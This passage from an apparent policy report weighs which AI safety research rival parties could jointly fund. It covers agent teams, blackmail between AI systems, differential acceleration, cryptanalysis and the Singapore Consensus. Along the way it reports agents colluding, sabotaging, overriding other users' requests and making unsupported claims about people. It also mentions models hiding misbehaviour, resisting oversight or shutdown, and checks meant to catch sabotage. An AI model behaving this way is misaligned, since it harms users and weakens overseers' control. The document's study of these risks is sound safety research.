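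Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, enough to meet the first goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget would cover treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

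In one version, a single agent faced this choice. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message each other. All nine ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

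Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to analyze the transcripts. They attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harm. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Each agent kept to its narrow assignment, which is often what a user wants.

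Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. This brought the teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. A company could adopt this remedy quickly and with little effort, though in this task it also means treating more patients and spending more money.

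Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so better models don't reliably solve the problem. By the standard of *Safetywashing*, research on it is therefore a good use of safety money. The result is weaker evidence about which choices are right, because Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as correct, and a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree.

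*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users shared something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people.

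The remedies varied too. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than trying again did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports more serious behaviour, including collusion and sabotage, in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

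Some research deals more directly with the risk of superintelligent systems threatening to create suffering. One proposal is to give an AI a *surrogate goal* by making it act as if it cared about something harmless. A blackmailer would then threaten that instead, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer carried out the threat. The AI must respond to such threats exactly as it would have responded to threats against its real goals. If it gave in less often, blackmailers would go back to threatening its real goals, and if it gave in more often, it would attract more blackmail.

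Many safety researchers with other moral views accept that this work is useful but would fund something else first. The disagreement is mostly about probabilities. They think an AI that is indifferent to people is a more likely danger than one that makes cruel threats, and easier to reduce by technical means.

The company's −1 for preventing conflict probably combines two different things. Companies already sell products in which several people's agents work together, so they have a commercial reason to improve coordination. They have much less reason to study blackmail between superintelligent systems. The scores might divide like this:

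| Research on AI conflict | Suffering-focused party | Flourishing-focused party | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination between agents | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Preventing threats | +5 | +0.5 | −3 |
| Both | +6 | +1 | −1 |

Everyone can now endorse the coordination work, but this makes the threat research harder to fund. The whole line of research left the company worse off by 1, so adding biodefence, worth +2 to the company, was enough to win its consent. If the company is going to fund coordination anyway, adding the threat research leaves it worse off by 3, which biodefence doesn't fully offset. The parties could fund biodefence and 60% of the threat research, which would leave the company 0.2 better off, or the suffering-focused party could make up the difference with a payment. That party shouldn't assume that companies will fund the research it cares about most because of their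 commercial interest in agent teams.

### Agreeing on proposals within a line

Even people who agree on a line of research may disagree about which projects to fund. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The researchers shared a field and came from just two organisations, so they had a good deal in common.

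Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. To build a benchmark, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

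The low initial agreement may partly reflect haste. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal. But 23% arose because reviewers had different factual expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21% because they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. More time would not necessarily settle these two kinds of disagreement, and reviewers with opposed moral views would disagree about importance even more.

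A joint fund should therefore have its reviewers talk before they vote, and should give little weight to a narrow preference. It could draw lots between proposals with similar scores, or split the money between them. Baig and colleagues also recommend asking researchers to judge only proposals in their own specialities, because much of the disagreement was about how well particular techniques would work.

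AI is better at research once someone has chosen the question. On TasteVal's eight measurable tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. Sherburn gives a range of 1.15 to 4.37 times for this advantage, so its size is uncertain. If AI speeds up measurable research most, it will help with capabilities and well-defined safety failures sooner than with problems that nobody knows how to score. Most research on threats between future AI systems involves problems that nobody knows how to score, so the suffering-focused party has a particular reason to fund good ways of measuring it.

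## AI capabilities to speed up or hold back

AI improves at different abilities at different rates, and developers have some choice about which come first. In the running example, faster general capability is a single project that only the company wants. The scores below instead show what each party would gain or lose if one capability arrived sooner. They are invented and use the same scale as before.

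| Capability | Suffering-focused party | Flourishing-focused party | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting and negotiation tools | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Defensive security | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Automated AI research | −3 | −4 | +7 |
| Cheaper computing hardware | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Artificial consciousness | −6 | −2 | +1 |

Better forecasting, negotiation and security benefit everyone, but only under assumptions that may not hold. Each of the other capabilities leaves at least one party worse off, so the parties could all accept it only with conditions or as part of a package.

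### Whether to choose at all

Some people reject this kind of sorting. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cost lives that AI could have saved. Effective accelerationists want all technology to advance as fast as possible. The best argument for their view is that nobody can predict what a technology will lead to. If predictions are no better than chance, favouring one technology over another only causes delay.

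At the other extreme, Tomasik suspects that faster technology is harmful on balance, though he allows for many exceptions. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on differential intellectual progress, he compares society to a crystal, which has fewer defects if it grows slowly. He also considers the reply that growth makes people more cooperative, because in a stagnant economy one person's gain is more often another's loss. His test is how much wiser society becomes for each step of growth. If advanced AI will arrive once the world economy has doubled, it is about ten years away at 7% growth and twenty at 3.5%. The faster growth would then leave society wiser when AI arrives only if people learned more than twice as much each year.

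Slowing the whole economy could also backfire. Tomasik quotes a commenter who points out that research is a tiny part of the world's output, so a cold war could slow growth while greatly speeding up military technology. Someone who fears AI should therefore care more about which technologies slow down than about how fast the economy grows.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his position between these two *defensive acceleration*. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and prefers those that don't put a central authority in charge. He agrees with the accelerationists that technology has mostly been very good for people, but thinks superintelligent AI is unusually dangerous. In a 2025 follow-up on defensive acceleration, he suggested that if legal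 liability proved too weak a safeguard, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

A company can easily support most of this programme because it can sell defensive products. The flourishing-focused party supports it because it reduces the risk of both catastrophe and tyranny. The suffering-focused party has a more mixed view, because strong defences make conquest and some kinds of threat harder but also protect people who are cruel to those in their power. A suffering-focused person might therefore support defensive acceleration only if rules on how owners may treat sentient beings were in force before the defences became unbreakable.

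### Forecasting and negotiation tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt for Forethought, makes a related proposal to speed up AI applications that help people see what is coming, coordinate with each other and deal with particular dangers. General progress would probably deliver many of these tools eventually, so the benefit of speeding them up is having them in time.

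Suppose a good forecasting tool will arrive in 24 months and a dangerous capability in 20, leaving people exposed for four months. A project that brings the tool forward by six months would instead give them two months to prepare. But if the project's discoveries also bring the dangerous capability forward by six months, people are still exposed for four months, starting six months sooner.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order that AI capabilities arrive in matters. AI could help malicious people build chemical or biological weapons, and it could also help the authorities predict when and how such people will attack. If forecasting is easier to automate than building weapons, faster AI progress could leave the authorities better prepared at each level of danger.

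Negotiation tools could help the parties find packages of projects that human negotiators would miss. The number of possible packages grows from fifteen with four projects to more than a million with twenty. An AI mediator could also keep each party's limit secret. Suppose a donor would pay up to $3 million for research on AI conflict and a company would accept as little as $2 million to do it. Each has a reason to hide its limit from the other, but both could tell the mediator, which would reveal only that a deal was possible.

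The donor would have to trust the mediator, which is difficult if the company built it. A company with a far better AI negotiator than anyone else could also take most of the gains from every agreement. The suffering-focused party's +1 depends on everyone getting access at the same time and being able to inspect how the tool works. Without those conditions, a small charity might be better off with human negotiators on both sides.

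### Defensive security

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They thought hospitals and water treatment plants were among the places most at risk. AI already helps defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years, and the companies wanted to use this "defenders' window", quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

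Some of the signatories make both the models that attackers could use and the products that defend against them, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm. They can also cause harm themselves. The day before the letter came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The warning may still be right, but the other parties have reason to want independent advice about how long the window will last.

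An AI capability that finds security flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether defenders can put a capability to use before harmful uses spread. One way to give defenders a head start is to restrict who gets the strongest version. When OpenAI was preparing to release its Astra model in September, it said the model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful functions at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

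Suppose trusted defenders have 90 days before attackers obtain an equally good model. A bank that can repair its systems in 60 days ends up safer. A hospital that needs 180 days spends three months with flaws that attackers can now find easily, and it may not qualify as a trusted tester. Faster defensive capability would help the hospital much more if it came with engineers to install the repairs. The company could supply these engineers as its contribution to a package. The moral parties would have good reason to ask for them, since a wave of successful attacks would also pressure governments to act hastily.

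### Automated AI research

AI companies want AI to do more of their research, which could speed up work on safety as well as capabilities. Chan and colleagues leave open which would speed up more, but suggest safety could lag because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour.

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This gives some idea of how much capabilities research has sped up, but it can't settle whether safety work has kept pace, since so much of that work is hard to specify.

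The moral parties could ask a company to offset any imbalance by dividing its computing power differently. Suppose it uses 10% of its research computing for safety and 90% for capabilities, and progress in each is proportional to the computing power used. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, the company will do only two thirds as much safety research per step in capability as before. Raising the safety share to about 14% would restore the old ratio and slow capabilities research by only about 5%. If AI made safety research only 20% faster instead of twice as fast, the safety share would have to rise to about 22%.

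That is a fairly small concession, so a package could remove one of the main objections to automated research. Another would remain, because even with the 14% share, capabilities would advance nearly three times as fast as before automation, and legislators, courts and schools would have about a third as long to respond to each advance. Chan and colleagues note that understanding a new technology and developing a response already takes years. They allow that rapid progress might push governments into useful reforms, but it might also push them into hasty restrictions.

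Someone also has to check the research that AI does. Chan and colleagues use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between the oversight this research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap because AI agents leave detailed records and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't tolerate. It could also widen the gap by producing more work than anyone can review and eroding the hands-on knowledge that human researchers need to spot mistakes. Researchers could use the time that automation saves them for oversight, but their employer may prefer that they work on the next model.

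The flourishing-focused party also worries that if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make decisions that once required the cooperation of hundreds, any of whom might have objected. The suffering-focused party may worry about the automated researchers themselves, if there is any chance that they can suffer and the company runs very many of them.

To find out whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research, Chan and colleagues want companies to compare AI's performance on both kinds of task and to ask staff on both kinds of team how much AI speeds them up. They also suggest testing how often a company's checks catch an AI that has been told to sabotage an experiment. None of these measures is reliable alone. Staff can misjudge their own productivity, and testing an AI that was told to sabotage can't show how often it would try unprompted. Still,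 the parties could agree in advance that the company will move more computing power to safety research whenever several measures show that research falling behind. That would be easier than agreeing on a forecast of what automation will do.

### Computing hardware

Chipmakers affect every AI capability at once. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik reports several of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that faster hardware would make AI harder to control. It could bring general AI sooner, leaving less time for reflection. It could also let more groups, including extreme ones, afford to join the race, and it could favour brute-force methods that produce less transparent systems. Tomasik doubts this last point because emulating a human brain on a computer would take brute force, yet the emulation might be easier to control than a system built on purely mathematical principles.

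Bostrom also warns of a *computing overhang*, in which developers have much more computing power than they know how to use. A single software insight could then make AI far more capable almost overnight. An overhang could undermine a slowdown that covered only AI models. Suppose computing power per dollar rises by 40% a year and developers stop large training runs for two years while chipmakers carry on. When training resumes, the same budget will buy almost twice as much computing power, so a sudden jump will undo part of the delay.

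Cheaper computing would let the company train its models and serve its customers at lower cost. It would also help university researchers and independent evaluators, who can't afford to repeat many of the experiments that large companies run. The flourishing-focused party has to weigh the risk that cheap chips spread dangerous capabilities more widely against the risk that scarce chips give more power to the few who own them. The suffering-focused party worries that a careless person could afford to run enormous numbers of programs that might have feelings.

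Cheap hardware also makes agreements harder to monitor. The draft treaty described earlier would monitor any group of chips above a size that cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of that much computing power halved every two years, it would fall below $16,000 by 2035, and inspectors would have to keep track of many more buyers.

The parties could respond by making chips easier to monitor as they become cheaper. Buterin's 2025 essay describes industrial AI chips that would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week. The company would get cheaper computing, and the moral parties would get a way to shut the chips down. That might bring the flourishing-focused party's score above zero, if it trusted the bodies in charge. The suffering-focused party would also want rules about what people may run on the chips, since weekly approval wouldn't establish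 whether the programs can suffer.

### Artificial consciousness

Tomasik opposes trying to build conscious machines, partly because the work would speed up AI in general. He also thinks society should become wiser and more humane before it creates minds it could mistreat. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he imagines violent video games whose selling point is that the enemies are conscious. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Software is easy to copy, so a single mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale.

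Tomasik quotes a defense of such work by Steve Grand, who created the artificial-life game *Creatures*. Grand wanted to learn what an imagination is by trying to build a very simple one, and hoped that this would lead people to ask better questions about themselves and other animals. Tomasik compares this to what Bostrom calls "second-guessing", the argument that people should develop a risky technology early so that others take the risks seriously while they are still small. Bostrom and Tomasik both distrust this reasoning because it can justify any speed, since one can say that going slowly gives people time to think or that going fast makes them think sooner. Tomasik adds that philosophers already have plenty of technical work to discuss.

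The case for studying consciousness without trying to create it is stronger. Companies are already training very large models for commercial reasons, and they can't deliberately avoid the risk of making one conscious unless somebody has an idea of what produces consciousness. Researchers can look for signs of it in models that already exist. A reliable test for consciousness would also help anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine, but the suffering-focused party should probably accept that risk, because without a test it can't tell whether the harm it fears most has already begun.

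In 2026 this question became a dispute between companies. Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, announced in October that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, Business Standard reported. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In December TechSpot reported that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

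The flourishing-focused party has reason to take Suleyman's warning seriously, because a model that believes it has interests might resist being shut down. But the warning is about what developers teach their models, and it isn't an argument against research on whether models can suffer. Anthropic's ban applies to users, and a company could enforce a rule like that without mentioning it in training, but models that learn from public text would probably come across the rule anyway.

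Suleyman also argued, in a 2025 essay, that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious. Tomasik, Metzinger and Suleyman could therefore all support a rule against designing products to have or imitate feelings, even though Suleyman's concern is for the people who would be deceived. They would disagree about what to do with a model that showed signs of distress. If a company trained it to stop showing them, a suffering-focused person would object that the company had removed the evidence and perhaps left the suffering. The company could meet this objection by letting outside researchers study the original version before changing it.

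In the table, the company would give up only 1 by promising not to develop conscious AI, less than it would lose by holding back any other capability. But if customers turned out to prefer companions that seemed to feel, the +1 could quickly become +5, and the company would expect much more in return. The moral parties should try to get this promise while the company would still accept little for it.

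### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Some AI can find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. In the second half of 2026, rival companies and the US government had to decide what to do about it, and they chose to speed up one thing and hold back another.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, said the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing its older cryptography and was still considering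 schemes like HAWK. Finding flaws now, he thought, would give people more confidence in the schemes that survived.

Later discoveries were more worrying. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

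On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted them to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported a faster transition in a joint statement the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three US government bodies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

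Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had expected the migration of their own systems to take several more years, but they brought it forward to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

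The companies could agree on faster migration for much the same reason that all three parties in the running example endorse evaluation tools. Migration costs money, but a company that protects its systems doesn't fall behind a rival that does the same, and both depend on the same internet. Neither moral party has an obvious reason to object, since stolen AI models could end up with people who would use them recklessly or cruelly.

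Withholding the methods is also easy to defend while many systems remain exposed. The pause in research is more controversial, and accounts of it differ. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. Reuters' sources said all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Anthropic had held off since October and Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention a pause, but they cited an argument against slowing the research, apparently with approval.

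That argument came from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports caution about disclosing a discovery but opposes slowing down discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, so a system that nobody is allowed to attack doesn't earn that trust. She also thinks nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

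Whether she is right depends largely on how well the laboratories can keep a secret. Suppose a hostile government has a 20% chance of discovering a weakness on its own before everyone has migrated, and would then do 100 units of damage. If American laboratories don't look for the weakness, the expected damage is 20. If they find it first, their warning lets defenders halve the damage, but there is also a 15% chance that the hostile government steals the discovery. The expected damage is then 16. With these numbers, the research is worth doing as long as the chance of theft is below 25%. A government that thought the laboratories' security was poor could reasonably want a pause, and better security would be a reason to end it.

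The pause also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working on cryptography, they could close about two thirds of that gap in two months, although a lead in general models may not carry over to a specialised field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would carry on, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

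According to Geo News, the NSA is considering stricter rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. It isn't clear whether these would be legal requirements. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government could classify their own work and forbid them to see it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the government is right to make such decisions because it has an unusually strong interest in encryption. But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so an early look could help it exploit a weakness as well as defend against it, and give it a motive to keep that weakness secret for longer than defenders would like.

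The parties could limit this danger by agreeing to loosen the restrictions on publishing the methods as the migration passes set milestones, since publication will do much less harm once most systems have migrated. Companies would then have another reason to migrate quickly, and the NSA would find it harder to extend the secrecy for its own purposes. Some risk would remain after the last milestone, because anyone who had recorded encrypted messages before the migration could use the published methods to read them.

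## What rival groups have agreed on in practice

The companies that agreed in 2026 to replace their cryptography faster were all responding to the same discoveries. Agreeing in advance on research that might prevent a danger is harder, especially across borders. Scientists, officials and companies from rival countries have tried twice in Singapore, and people who otherwise want opposite things from AI have joined in two public statements. Such agreements matter only if they change how somebody spends money, assigns staff or writes rules.

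### Two lists of priorities from Singapore

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to work on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. They took part as individuals, so the document doesn't bind their employers.

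A committee of eight had prepared a draft. It drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and 33 governments back, and also on research priorities published by developers, governments and academics. Participants commented over several rounds, and the writers tried to keep to points of broad consensus. This process makes it easy to add a topic that some participants value and none oppose. A topic that one group badly wants and another dislikes probably has little chance, because participants don't trade support for one topic for support for another.

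The participants didn't have to agree about how dangerous AI is. Some experts find it implausible that humans will lose control of AI within the next several years, while others think it likely. Tegmark and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. Sceptics and pessimists can both support that, since each side expects the evidence to favour it. This approach would not work for disagreements about values, because measurement can't settle them.

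Some topics are also *areas of mutual interest*, which the 2025 edition defines as research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. The analogy is to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety. In AI, these areas include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and warnings that a new system could help criminals. But methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share.

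*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) slightly changed the definition of an area of mutual interest to one where developers face minimal downside risks from collaborating. In the running example, this would allow a score slightly below zero, whereas the first definition requires a score above zero. Casper and colleagues probably intend both conditions to hold, since they also write that this research serves every party. But low risk alone gives a company no reason to put its best people on a project.

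The second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. The Chinese contributors this time included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas those to the first edition had come mostly from universities and research institutes.

The risks had also changed. In 2025 the writers thought AI systems could not yet escape human control. A year later they called behaviour that undermines control a major practical challenge for safety testing. Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

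Incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them, so the 2026 edition expands a short subsection on *societal resilience* into one of its four main sections. Societal resilience means preparing society to cope with failures and misuse. A companion report adds ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

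### What the lists leave open

The Singapore Conference on AI set out to identify and prioritise research areas, but the 2025 edition lists 13 topics and suggests further work on nearly all of them, without putting any first. The 2026 edition is more selective. It describes three problems as critical: misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight. It also names the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but it doesn't rank the areas or suggest how to divide a budget among them. The three parties in the running example could use the list to discard irrelevant proposals, but they would still have to bargain over the rest.

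Neither list of priorities includes slowing AI development. Both editions leave out policy research and present safety as a way of giving innovation "maximal space". However, they support research on limiting particular abilities within a model. The 2025 edition proposes work on systems that are less autonomous, less general or less intelligent. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at predicting how proteins fold, but it is easy to control because it can't act on its own or do anything else. The 2026 edition favours filtering weapons-related material out of training data and removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models. Companies can accept measures like these fairly easily, because most customers never use the abilities being removed.

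People with suffering-focused views get less from the lists. The 2025 edition includes relevant research on how models develop personas and how AI agents can learn to cooperate. Its closest reference to digital minds is part of a sentence about how institutions might adapt if people came to recognise AI systems as autonomous entities, and it doesn't discuss whether those systems could suffer. The 2026 priorities for the seven policy areas include tests of groups of agents, which companies need for their own products, but nothing on threats between AI systems or the systems' welfare. A suffering-focused donor could still endorse the lists as better than nothing, but would have to fund much of the work they care about most separately.

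It is hard to find anything that changed because of the lists. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority present the 2025 edition as a research roadmap and a common language for governments and developers. They do not mention a fund or a binding rule.

Some governments have since done more work together. Singapore's AI safety institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents could complete 12 realistic workplace tasks without leaking data. They found that an agent could finish a task successfully and still mishandle the data. In another exercise in 2026, people from 14 countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages.

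But an international network of safety institutes had already run a joint pilot test before the first edition came out (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*), so the later tests might have happened without any consensus document. The first edition called for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with capabilities, but a year later Casper and colleagues reported that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. They also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so companies need stronger incentives to use them.

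In both lists, parties support the same research because their goals coincide or because each has its own reason to want it. Nobody had to give anything up to join, which probably explains why so many rivals could agree and why the agreement has had so little visible effect.

### Research that rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues, whose work the Singapore Consensus cites when it defines areas of mutual interest, describe four risks of rival states working together on AI safety. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, as training on human feedback did. It might help one rival catch up with the other. It might reveal secrets, for instance if the two sides studied how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure and had to discuss where that infrastructure was weak. And a partner might use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both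 sides would rely on.

They then considered how far these risks affect four kinds of research. The table gives the main considerations on each side.

| Research area | What keeps the risk down | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | They confirm claims about a system without improving it | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware, or a hidden backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
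| Shared protocols | They write down what all sides already know | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Each side can see some of what the other does on a shared system | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build something dangerous |
| Evaluations | They measure abilities instead of adding to them | Methods for getting the best performance out of a model can also improve it |

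Verification and protocols came out as the best areas for rivals to cooperate on. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not help build a better model. Rivals can also limit checks to facts they have agreed to disclose. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was set in advance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

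Protocols carry even less technical risk, because nobody needs access to anyone else's models to write one. If countries shared a definition of an AI incident, for example, they could combine their incident records. The risk is mainly political, since governments and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. Rivals could build a shared computing cluster for safety research, much as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN, but a partner could also use the computers to train a dangerous system. Software for running tests is safer to share.

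Evaluations can reveal useful techniques. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers can use this instruction to find out what a model can do, but anyone who wants a better model can use it too. A good test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build that ability. Tests for false or biased content are much less sensitive, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation on evaluations in general.

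Rival states have more reason to hesitate to cooperate on evaluation tools than the three parties in the running example, because they also care about their relative position. If a joint testing method improves both countries' models but helps the weaker country more, the stronger one may count it as a loss. A charity and a company don't usually compete like this. Rival states could still share the tests that the moral parties want most, such as tests for malicious personas, as long as these required little secret information.

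### Two precedents from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while thousands of their warheads were aimed at each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such work helped the two governments make progress on arms control. A treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests came into force in 1990. Joint research contributed to a change in the rules in this case, but the two governments had already agreed on a limit and needed a way to check it, whereas today's AI powers have agreed on very few limits.

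In one of the few such agreements, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scientists in the two countries have been more willing to cooperate than their governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

The other precedent needed no agreement. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This made the United States safer, because an unauthorised explosion could have started a war. Early versions were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

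Bucknall and colleagues think a country might do the same with a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval. The comparison is limited because many AI safety techniques make a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. A laboratory that shares such a technique with a rival may also help the rival attract customers.

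### Low risk is not the same as high value

Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area and don't claim to have definitively identified the best areas. Their comparison shows where cooperation is least dangerous, but those areas may not be the most worthwhile.

The 2026 Singapore definition refers to minimal downside, which could encourage negotiators to choose the project with the lowest risk even when another has a higher net value. Suppose joint work on verification would bring a country a benefit of 3 and a risk worth 1, while joint work on evaluations would bring a benefit of 8 and a risk worth 4. A negotiator who looked only at risk would wrongly choose verification, with a net value of 2, over evaluations, with a net value of 4.

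There is, however, a good independent argument for verification, because its value depends on what other agreements it makes possible. If neither side can check whether the other has slowed down, a reliable method of checking could be worth far more than the research itself would suggest, though it could be worth very little if the two governments have no intention of limiting anything.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

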